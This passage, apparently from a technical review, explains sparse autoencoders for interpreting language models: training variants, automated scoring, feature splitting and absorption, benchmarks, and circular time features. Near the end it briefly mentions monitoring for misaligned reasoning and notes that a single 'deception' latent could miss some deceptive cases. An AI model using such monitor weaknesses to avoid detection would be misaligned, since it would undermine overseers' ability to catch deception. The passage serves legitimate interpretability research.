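The thresholds can't be learned from the loss on a single token, because moving a threshold slightly almost never changes which latents are active, and so the loss stays the same. The average loss over many tokens does change smoothly, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this change from the values that fall in a narrow window around the threshold. Raising the threshold would switch these off, which lowers the sparsity penalty by λ for each one but usually increases the reconstruction error. If the penalty would fall by more than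 the error would rise, training raises the threshold. Researchers can't set the number of active latents in advance, as they can with TopK, so they have to try several values of λ to get the number they want.

On Google's Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK at the same sparsity, and often slightly better. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK beat TopK on two smaller models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK also beat JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small. On Gemma 2 2B, it had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU, but at most sparsity levels its reconstructions degraded the model's predictions more.

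These comparisons mostly measure reconstruction, and better reconstruction doesn't necessarily mean cleaner concepts. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had people and a language model rate randomly chosen latents, and JumpReLU, TopK and the earlier Gated SAE got about the same ratings. Gao and colleagues point out that in the extreme case of k = 1 and an unlimited dictionary, an SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each one its own latent. We would learn nothing from such a dictionary, which is again k-means with one cluster per activation.

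### Pythia: scoring latents with a language model

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models with 512 and 1,024 dimensions. One training run took less than an hour on a single graphics processor. To judge whether the latents were interpretable, they used automated interpretation, a method that researchers at OpenAI had developed for neurons:

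1. Run the model on 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens each, and record how active the latent is on every token.
2. Show GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the strongest activations, and ask it for a description of what the latent responds to.
3. Give the description to GPT-3.5, and ask it to predict the latent's activation on each token of ten new fragments. Five of these contain strong activations and five are random.
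4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This is the latent's score.

The first five latents in layer 1, in the dictionary's arbitrary order, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The description that scored 0.55 was about the letter W and words that begin with it. The one that scored −0.11, "actions performed by a subject or object", could apply to nearly any sentence.

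For their main comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used dictionaries with twice as many latents as the residual stream had dimensions. They scored 150 latents per layer against 150 directions from each of four baselines: the individual entries of the residual stream, random directions, principal component analysis, and independent component analysis (ICA), which finds directions along which the data are as far from a bell curve as possible. The SAE latents scored much higher than all four in the early layers, but they were level with ICA by layer 4 and had hardly any advantage in the final layer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that SAEs may work less well in later layers, or that GPT-4 may struggle to describe latents that mainly influence the output, since it sees only the input text.

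Dictionary size made little difference to the scores. Dictionaries with fewer latents than dimensions scored about as well, so the scores alone are not evidence that the SAE had separated features in superposition.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the latents affect the model's predictions. Given a prompt like "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the model should continue with "Bob". They ran the model on a second version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", and copied latent values from that run into the first until the predictions matched. This took fewer changes with SAE latents than with principal components. An SAE trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, which suggests that sparsity was responsible. The task is narrow, though, and they left open whether the result holds for others.

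The reconstructions lost a lot of information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstructions, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

### A one-layer model: human ratings

Bricken and colleagues instead studied one tiny model in detail. It had a single layer with 512 MLP neurons, and their main SAE had 4,096 latents. They excluded the 168 latents that were never active on 100 million tokens and the 292 that were active less than once per million tokens, so their ratings cover the remaining 89%.

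They trusted human judgement more than any automatic score. One of the authors rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. To avoid looking only at the strongest examples, they divided each unit's range of activations into 11 equal intervals and scored the intervals separately. The maximum was 14 points:

- up to 3 for the rater's confidence in an interpretation
- up to 5 for how well the active tokens fit it
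- up to 3 for how well it fit the tokens that the unit makes more likely as the next word
- up to 3 for how specific it was

The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 means the rater could not form a guess. The gap is large, but it comes from one rater, 412 intervals and a very small model.

For a larger sample, they used Anthropic's model Claude for automated interpretation and gave it examples from the whole range of activations. Latents again scored higher than neurons. In a second test, Claude used only the description to predict which tokens a latent or neuron makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

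The second test gives better evidence that a latent belongs to the model and not just to the text. An SAE's training uses only the activations, not what the model does with them afterwards. If a description based on the input also predicts the latent's effect on the output, a pattern in the text alone can't easily explain the match. The first test doesn't check the effect on the output, and latents from a copy of the model with shuffled weights got a higher median score on it than latents from the original model.

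The best-known example is a latent for Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens where this latent is active. Removing the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron was equivalent to it, and the most similar one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Bricken and colleagues chose this latent because a script is easy to check by computer, so it gives cleaner results than a typical latent.

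They also measured how much of the MLP layer the SAE had captured. Replacing the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstructions increased the model's loss by 21% of the amount that removing the MLP layer did, so they reported that the latents recovered 79% of the loss. Figures like this can make an SAE look better than it is, because removing part of a model harms its predictions so much. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent SAE, trained on the residual stream of GPT-4, recovered 98.2% of the loss by this kind of measure. But with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% as much computing power.

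### Claude 3 Sonnet

Research through 2023 left open whether SAEs would work on a large model. Templeton and colleagues then trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models at the time. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations.

Many latents represented fairly abstract concepts. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian and several other languages, and also in pictures, although the SAE was trained only on activations from text. Another responded to errors in code. It was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on a misspelled word in an English sentence.

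Setting these latents to artificial values changed the model's output in ways that fit their descriptions. The model produced an error message for a bug-free program when the code error latent was set to three times its normal maximum. It described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when the latent for the bridge was set to ten times its maximum. Because these values were so extreme, the results are weaker evidence of what the directions do in ordinary text.

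Templeton and colleagues also used automated interpretation to score 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, and the latents scored significantly higher on average. For 82% of the latents they checked, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent, so most of these latents did not simply duplicate individual neurons.

The dictionary was far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them, even in the largest SAE. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training data. By their estimate, a dictionary would need about a billion living latents to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. They thought that finding all the features in every layer with the methods of the time would take much more computing power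 than training the model had.

The 2024 study showed that SAEs find interpretable directions in large models, but not that each latent is one whole concept. Later work found that a latent can cover only part of a concept, or fail to activate on cases that a more specific latent covers. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged the underlying problem that nobody knows how closely an SAE's loss, which rewards accurate and sparse reconstructions, matches what researchers want.

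### Weak activations

A latent's strongest activations nearly always match its apparent concept better than its weaker ones do. Bricken and colleagues showed this with a histogram of the Arabic latent's activations, coloured by whether each token was Arabic. Arabic tokens made up 98% of the strongest activations but only 25% of the weakest. Even 25% is about 190 times the share of Arabic in the data, and the test counted punctuation as non-Arabic even in the middle of Arabic text.

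One explanation is geometric. Suppose two features are at right angles, and a latent's direction is 20° away from the first, towards the second. The latent responds to the first feature with a strength of 0.94 and to the second with 0.34. If both features are equally strong and never occur together, the twenty examples that activate the latent most will all show the first feature, and the latent will look monosemantic.

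Weak activations may also have harmless explanations, such as lower confidence that the concept is present or a marginal example. The Golden Gate Bridge latent is weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. Templeton and colleagues list several such possibilities but cannot choose between them. They are not too worried, because strong activations have the most influence on the model's output. They also note that setting very small activations to zero makes latents more specific and barely affects the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues report that TopK has a similar effect. But if a latent's direction is slightly off, removing its weak activations hides the error without correcting it.

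### What automated scores miss

Automated interpretation can have the same bias. In the procedure of Cunningham and colleagues, GPT-4 sees only fragments with strong activations, and half of the test fragments also contain strong activations. When they tested only on random fragments, the scores dropped a lot, although the SAE latents still scored higher than the baselines, especially in early layers. Random fragments are a poor test of rare latents, which will probably not be strongly active in any of them.

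Another weakness is that overly broad descriptions can score well. Gao and colleagues mention a latent that responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scores well because it covers every case where the latent is active. It also covers many cases where the latent is inactive, but a test that includes few of these cases will not reveal the error. This problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their latents become more specific.

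Correcting for this is difficult. Suppose a latent is active on one token in 10,000, and a description catches all of these but wrongly predicts activity on one token in 1,000. The description is right about 99.9% of tokens, yet it produces ten false positives for every correct prediction of activity. When Bricken and colleagues reweighted their test examples to match how often each kind occurs in real text, many latents' scores fell to nearly zero. They did not conclude that the latents were bad, because with this kind of scoring, tiny errors lower the score sharply and descriptions that almost never predict activity have an advantage.

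### Measuring monosemanticity directly

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, tried to assess SAEs without relying on descriptions. They used five datasets with labels, such as news topics or parts of speech, to measure how differently each unit behaves from one label to another. They compared the entries of the activations in Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1 with the latents of existing SAEs for these models.

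Their simpler measure lists the 80 units with the highest average activation for each label and counts how many appear on every list. With four parts of speech, the overlap was about 38% in Gemma-2-2B and about 18% in an SAE with roughly 16,000 latents. That is an improvement, but many of the most active latents for nouns are still among the most active for verbs. Part of the drop may come from the SAE having more units, which makes lists of 80 less likely to overlap by chance.

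The second measure looks at the full distribution of a unit's activations for each label. Call these distributions f₁ to fₖ and their average M. The unit's separability score is

√( H(M) − (1/k) Σ H(fᵢ) ) / √(log₂ k)

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The score is 0 if the unit behaves identically for every label and 1 if the distributions do not overlap at all. Averaged over all units, the results for Gemma-2-2B were:

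| Dataset | Model's own units | SAE, 16,000 latents | SAE, 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

The SAEs did better on every dataset, and the larger one did best. But separability is not quite the same as monosemanticity. A unit with an activation of about 2 for sport and about 5 for business would score highly, although it responds to both. Fereidouni and colleagues call such a unit monosemantic, which stretches the usual meaning of the word. They also give the maximum score of 1 to any unit whose activations all come from one label, so a latent that is active on only a handful of examples could get that score by luck. Like a probe, the method can only test concepts that somebody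 has already labelled.

If each SAE latent stood for one concept, switching off the latents for a topic should remove that topic and leave the others alone. Fereidouni and colleagues compared this with switching off the model's own units, and the SAE gave the more precise result in only 19 of 40 comparisons. When they instead weakened each activation according to how typical it was of the target concept, the SAE was more precise in 38 of 40. The latents do separate concepts better than the model's own units, but much of that separation lies in how strongly a latent is active rather than in whether it is active at all.

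## When one latent is not one concept: splitting and absorption

The sparsity penalty, which is meant to make an SAE separate concepts, can also make it merge concepts that often occur together or split one concept across many latents. This happens because the training loss rewards sparse codes regardless of what their entries represent.

### Why merging is cheaper

The "red French" example above showed how merging latents can lower the L1 penalty. When two directions of length 1 at right angles occur together, the penalty with separate latents is (1 + 1)λ = 2λ. One merged latent reconstructs the activation just as well with a penalty of about 1.41λ, because the sum of the two directions has length 1.41.

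JumpReLU's penalty counts active latents, so merging two that fire together into one halves their contribution to it. TopK and BatchTopK limit the number of active latents instead of penalizing it, so the same merger leaves room for another latent to reduce the error elsewhere.

If the two concepts also occur separately, the SAE still needs a latent for each. Merging independent concepts therefore requires spare latents for the combinations, which larger dictionaries have. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and shape, while a larger one might learn nine, one for each combination. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) reported composed latents of this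 kind in toy models with two hidden dimensions.

### Splitting

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the same one-layer model. One latent responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In a larger dictionary, three latents replaced it: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. They called this feature splitting.

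The same arithmetic can explain it. Suppose that all base64 text shares a direction b, that each of the three kinds adds another direction, and that all four directions are at right angles. Representing them separately takes four latents, with a penalty of 2 per token. Three merged latents, each pointing along b plus one of the added directions, reconstruct everything just as well with a penalty of 1.41, so the general latent is redundant. A dictionary with room for only one of these latents would do better with the general one, because b is present in all base64 text.

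Any two of the merged directions share b, so their cosine similarity is 0.5. Splitting therefore leaves a cluster of similar decoder directions where the smaller dictionary had a single latent.

Whether this matters depends on how the model uses the general concept. If the model uses "base64" as a single concept, no latent in the larger dictionary corresponds to that concept. But some splits are harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports separate latents for tokens that start with a capital L and a lowercase l. Both are easy to find, and a researcher who wants "starts with L" can add them together.

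### Absorption

In the base64 example, the narrow latents cover every case of the general concept. When they cover only some cases, the general latent remains but stops responding to those cases. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. For example, because the word "short" always starts with S, an SAE with latents for "starts with S" and "short" can use one fewer active latent by adding the S direction to the "short" latent and leaving the S latent off for that word.

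Unlike the merging of independent concepts, this needs no spare latents. Chanin and colleagues proved that it lowers the loss. Let δ be the amount of the S direction that the "short" latent takes over, from 0 to 1. On the word "short", the S latent's entry drops to 1 − δ, and the reconstruction stays exact. Their proof lets the "short" latent's decoder direction grow longer, so the penalty for the word falls from 2 to 1. If the direction must keep length 1, the penalty is

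1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

which falls from 2 to about 1.41. Either way, each increase in δ lowers the penalty, so training favours complete absorption.

Chanin and colleagues also produced absorption in a toy experiment with four features at right angles. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When the second feature occurred only together with the first, the first latent switched off whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent's direction became a mixture of both features.

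Absorption can also happen when the overlap is imperfect. In another version, the second feature occurred with the first 95% of the time and alone otherwise. The first latent had a value of 1 when its feature occurred alone, but only 0.67 when both were present. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption.

### The missing S words

To look for absorption in real models, Chanin and colleagues chose a concept for which they knew the correct answers, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the activation at that word. They trained a linear probe for each letter and compared it with the most similar latent in each of many SAEs. Most of the SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection by Google DeepMind.

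No SAE matched the probes. One latent in layer 3 looked like a clear "starts with S" latent and had an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect). But it did not activate on "short", although the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. A different latent, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens, activated instead. Its decoder direction had about a fifth of the S latent's similarity to the probe, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it added a similar amount of the probe's "starts with S" direction.

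Switching off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for the letter S. When Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from this latent before switching it off, the effect was no longer significant. This is good evidence that the latent carried the information about the letter and that the model used it.

They then measured how often this happens:

1. Find the latent, or group of split latents, that best identifies a letter.
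2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of these latents are silent.
3. For each word, estimate how much switching off each active latent would hurt the model's preference for the right letter.
4. Count the word as absorbed if one latent has a much larger effect than any other and its direction is at least slightly similar to the probe's.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including some trained on Llama and Qwen models. Wider and sparser SAEs had higher rates. In later work that used a version of this measure, a BatchTopK SAE with about 65,000 latents had a rate of 0.49.

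The original measure probably underestimates absorption, since it ignores cases where the absorption is partial or spread across several latents. But spelling may be an unusually bad case, because a word's first letter never changes, so every latent for a specific word could absorb it. Absorption rates for concepts such as "sarcasm" could be quite different, and nobody has a complete list of correct answers for those.

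Absorption is also easy to miss. The S latent's strongest examples all start with S, so a person or a language model reading them would label it "starts with S" without noticing that "short" is missing.

### Stitching dictionaries together

If dictionary size changes which latents appear, one size may be the right one. Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find canonical units, their term for a unique and complete set of features that cannot be broken down further. They used eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, and two SAEs from Gemma Scope.

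Their first method, stitching, moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. For each latent in the larger SAE, Leask and colleagues found the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one. In the GPT-2 SAEs, they classed a latent as novel if this similarity was below 0.7. Adding novel latents to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstructions. Adding the others usually made them worse, because the SAE then represented the same information twice. They therefore used these latents to replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE. By alternating the two steps, they gradually turned the 768-latent SAE into one with 12,288 latents, and both kinds of step reduced the error on average.

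Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. One responds to "make sure", and the smallest SAE has no similar latent. On tokens where this latent was active, the smallest SAE's error was 0.77 higher than the larger one's, compared with 0.48 on other tokens. The smallest SAE was therefore missing information, not just representing it more coarsely.

The second method, the meta-SAE, tests whether latents can be broken down. It is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on activations. Leask and colleagues trained one with 2,304 latents on the directions of a 49,152-latent SAE, using about four meta-latents per direction. It decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into a sum of meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. We would expect the capital-E meta-latent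 if the Einstein latent had absorbed the first-letter feature.

As a check on the decompositions, GPT-4o-mini read the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and tried to pick that latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The other four options were random latents, though, so a rough match was often enough to identify the right one.

Many of the meta-latents also resembled latents that a small SAE had learned directly from activations, which supports the idea that large dictionaries learn combinations of what small ones learn. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The model might have a separate Einstein feature that lies near "scientist" and "German", and the unexplained part might be what is specific to Einstein. A meta-SAE also limits how many latents can be active, which favors merging concepts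 just as it does in the original SAE, so its parts may not be basic either.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete set of basic features and recommend trying several sizes for each task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist at all.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that the problem lies in the training objective and that a simple change can reduce it. A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries, each of which includes all the smaller ones. Their main version has 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 must reconstruct the activation on their own, and so must the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and the full set. The loss adds up the five errors:

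Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖², where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents

This penalizes absorption. Suppose the S latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent comes much later. If the S latent is active on "short", the smallest dictionary fails to reconstruct only the word's own direction, and the squared error is 1. If the S latent is inactive, the smallest dictionary fails to reconstruct both directions, and the error is 2. The same extra error arises in every nested dictionary that includes the S latent but not the "short" latent. If two latents always enter the nested dictionaries together, absorption between them adds no such error.

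Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka SAEs with BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. With an average of 40 active latents per token:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE's latent for female words had stopped responding to "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a "Lily" latent, but its general latent for female words still responded to the name. Training a Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer.

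### SAEBench

Reconstruction error would have ranked the Matryoshka SAE below BatchTopK. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, built a test suite that also measures other properties. It has eight measures:

| Measure | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Replace activations with reconstructions and see how well the model still predicts text, for a given number of active latents |
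| Automated interpretation | Have a language model describe a latent, then use the description to predict which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | Train a classifier for a labelled concept on only the few most relevant latents |
| Absorption | Look for first-letter latents that fail on particular words |
| RAVEL | Change one fact through the latents, such as the country Paris is in, and check that others, such as its language, stay the same |
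| Unlearning | Suppress latents linked to hazardous biology, and check that the model loses this knowledge but keeps the rest |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Train a classifier on data where, say, profession and gender always coincide, switch off the gender latents, and see whether it then goes by profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Switch off the latents for one class and check that only the classifier for that class gets worse |

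Karvonen and colleagues tested over 200 SAEs of seven types. With 40 to 200 active latents per token, Matryoshka SAEs did best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. They did worse than TopK and BatchTopK on reconstruction, and above 200 active latents they often had no advantage. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, most other types scored worse on absorption and SCR, while Matryoshka SAEs generally improved on SCR and scored only slightly worse on absorption. Their advantage on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, possibly because that model represents concepts like professions less clearly.

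Two of these five wins now look doubtful. David Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, audited six of its tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). When Chanin measured TPP five times on the same SAE, switching off 50 latents each time, the standard deviation of the scores was 23% of their average. With 500 latents switched off, both TPP and SCR scores fell as training went on, which would mean training makes an SAE worse. On artificial data with known features, SAEs that had recovered the features less well tended to get higher SCR scores when many latents were switched off.

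The audit did not include the absorption measure, where the difference between 0.49 and 0.05 is large. Reduced absorption is therefore the best-supported benefit of Matryoshka SAEs, although the evidence comes mostly from spelling tasks. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested training does not guarantee that the same latents will appear in another run.

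### Latents that follow the wording

Even a latent without gaps can respond to something less interesting than its label suggests. An activation contains information about the exact token, its spelling and its formatting, and an SAE has to reconstruct all of this with a limited number of latents. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a latent that seems to represent backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. The latent is active on the word "wait", even in a request to wait by an entrance.

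Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on activations averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens instead of on single-token activations. Their Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs this average, while their Cross-Chunk SAE uses it to predict the average of a neighbouring chunk from the same document. The model processes the two chunks separately. Neighbouring passages usually share a topic more than they share exact words, so storing exact wording is less useful for prediction than for reconstruction.

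Wang and colleagues trained all their SAEs on one billion tokens, using Qwen3.5-9B-Base and dictionaries of 65,536 latents. To see what a typical latent represents, they sampled 1,000 from each SAE and examined ten strongly activating texts per latent. They counted a latent as high-level if at least six of the texts shared a concept that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, explained. In the Mean-Chunk SAE, 34.8% of the sampled latents were high-level, compared with 17.2% in a BatchTopK SAE trained on single tokens. After cue words were removed from reasoning texts, the Mean-Chunk SAE still detected 66% of the backtracking, while the two token-level SAEs detected less than 5%.

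The backtracking result is the stronger evidence because it tests a specific failure of token-level latents. The percentages partly reflect what the researchers were looking for. A model that predicts text has to represent spelling and punctuation, so an accurate dictionary should contain latents for them. Averaging also means that a chunk-level latent can't show which token a concept belongs to. And the chunk-level SAEs still use BatchTopK, so their training still favors merging concepts that occur together.

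In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used the model's weights, without any text, to calculate which output tokens each latent makes more likely. About a quarter of the latents in SAEs for two Gemma-2 models promoted a coherent group of tokens, though the exact share depends on the thresholds they chose. One such group included "ice", "frozen" and "refrigeration", which share a meaning, but another consisted largely of tokens beginning with "ex". The remaining latents may still matter, for example by influencing which earlier tokens the next layer attends to, but a description of the texts that activate them could miss this.

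### What SAEs are good for

These faults matter more in some uses than in others. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) distinguish between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones. For known concepts, simpler methods often work better than SAEs. Across 113 classification tasks, classifiers trained on SAE latents did not beat classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. Peng and colleagues point out that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. Absorption is another reason to expect worse results, at least when a single latent is used as a detector.

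An SAE is more useful when the researcher is trying to discover which concepts matter. Peng and colleagues give the example of finding which concepts in a news headline predict how many people will click on it. A "surprise" latent that misses some surprising headlines can still suggest that surprise matters, and the researcher can then test this with a better measure of surprise.

The argument is convincing for concepts that have their own latent. Splitting could still hide a broad concept by spreading its effect over dozens of narrow latents, each too weakly correlated to stand out. A dictionary can also lack the concept, as the "make sure" example shows. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs are also getting better at tasks with known concepts.

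Two large interpretability teams have given up complete decomposition as their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that the team's priorities have shifted substantially over the past year, towards research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate recent misbehaviour by AI systems and a concern that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as more of its thinking happens internally, so the change reflects more than the performance of SAEs.

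One of the team's new priorities is detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not put into words. Absorption would be a serious problem for a monitor that relied on a single "deception" latent, because that latent could fail to activate in deceptive cases that a more specific latent covers.

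## Clustering the learned directions, from 2024

A large dictionary can split a concept into several similar decoder directions where a smaller dictionary has one. An obvious fix is to cluster the directions and treat each cluster as a single candidate concept. From 2024, researchers also began to argue that some of these groups reflect structure in the model itself, not just a by-product of training the dictionary. A concept like the day of the week may occupy two or more dimensions in the model, in which case no single latent could represent it.

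### Features that need two dimensions

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, gave a definition of such features. A cloud of points in a plane is not enough, because it could come from two ordinary one-dimensional features side by side. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates divides it into two parts, a and b, that meet at least one of these conditions:

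- The feature is separable, meaning that a and b are statistically independent. Their example is the latitude and longitude of a place.
- The feature is a mixture, meaning that b is zero for some of the inputs, and these inputs form a distinct group. Their example is dog breeds, if each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time.

If no rotation and shift works, the feature is irreducible. Points spaced evenly around a circle are an example. Whichever way the axes point, knowing one coordinate narrows the other to at most two values, so the coordinates are never independent. Also, no straight line passes through more than two of the points.

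Real activations rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. The separability index is

S = min I(a; b)

where I is mutual information (how much knowing a tells you about b) and the minimum is over all rotations. The mixture index is

M = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

where f is the feature's value and the maximum is over all vectors v and numbers c. In two dimensions, v and c define a straight line, and M is the largest share of the points that fits inside a narrow band around such a line. The setting ε, usually 0.1, controls the width of the band. An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M.

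Some simple shapes illustrate the scale. If three equally common dog breeds sit at the corners of a triangle, a band along one side contains two of them, so M is 0.67. For points spread evenly around a circle, M is about 0.22. For seven evenly spaced points, one for each day of the week, M is 2/7, or about 0.29. Under a literal reading of the definition, these seven points are a mixture, because a line through any two of them contains a distinct group of inputs. The days of the week count as a good candidate only because the index measures mixture by degree.

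### From a dictionary to a circle

Two atoms can span the plane of a circle, but the SAE then needs both for most points. If the dictionary has room, the SAE can place extra atoms around the circle and rebuild each point from the nearest one or two, which lowers the sparsity penalty for the same reason merging does. With seven evenly spaced atoms, one for each day of the week, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.62. Monday and Thursday have a similarity of −0.90, but a chain of neighbours still connects them.

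Engels and colleagues used this to search for multi-dimensional features:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between decoder directions. For Mistral 7B, whose SAEs had 65,536 latents, they linked each latent to its two most similar ones and removed links below 0.5.
2. Treat each connected piece of this graph as a cluster. For GPT-2, with about 25,000 latents, they used spectral clustering instead and asked for 1,000 clusters.
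3. Run many activations through the SAE, set every latent outside the cluster to zero, and decode what is left. Skip tokens on which no latent in the cluster is active.
4. Apply principal component analysis to these partial reconstructions and look at the components two at a time.
5. Compute S and M for each pair of components and average them over the pairs.

They first tried this on artificial data from two circles in perpendicular planes. The atoms of an SAE with 64 latents lay almost exactly in the two planes. Clustering separated the atoms perfectly by plane, and the partial reconstructions reproduced both circles.

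In layer 7 of GPT-2, the method found the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century, each arranged in order around a circle. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, it found circles for days and months. On Mistral's circles, "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. The circle usually appeared in the second and third components, while the first measured how strongly the concept was present, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

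The circles are unlikely to be an accident, because nobody gave the method the order of the days. They are also rare. Engels and colleagues looked through about 500 of the GPT-2 clusters and about 2,000 of roughly 2,700 in Mistral, and in Mistral they found nothing else obviously interesting and irreducible. They had picked the GPT-2 circles by eye before checking how the two indices ranked them. When they multiplied S by 1 − M, the days ranked 9th of 1,000 clusters, the years 15th and the months 28th. When they combined the indices another way, the months dropped to 105th. The indices help narrow the search, but a person still has to decide which high-scoring clusters mean anything.

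Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few multi-dimensional features. There may not be many, the clustering may be missing some, or most may have more than two dimensions and be hard to recognise in a plot.

### Computing with the circles

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". These are modular arithmetic problems, where counting starts again after 7 days or 12 months.

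| Model | Days correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the task, so finding a circle doesn't establish that the model computes with it.

For the two models that could do the task, they changed the activation at the word "Monday" or "January". They used labelled prompts to find a plane in which the days lie on a circle, moved the activation to another day's position, and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day, so the position on the circle is sufficient for this task. Averaging out the rest prevents other copies of the information from interfering, but as a result the test doesn't measure how much the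 model normally relies on those copies.

The plane that came from clustering the SAE's directions also worked. Its effect is measured as the model's score (logit) for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so a negative number means that the new answer scored higher. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the average was −2.01 with the SAE's plane and −2.58 with a plane fitted to labelled prompts. When the same two planes were used at layer 6, the SAE's plane still gave −2.32, but the labelled one gave 0.03, meaning that the two answers scored about the same on average. This is one task in one model, but it is a rare case of an unsupervised method finding something that transferred better than its supervised counterpart.

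Two more experiments suggest that the circle represents time as a continuous quantity. When Engels and colleagues moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. The activation shifted towards Sunday for phrases like "very early on Monday" and towards Tuesday for phrases like "very late on Monday".

### Latents that are active together

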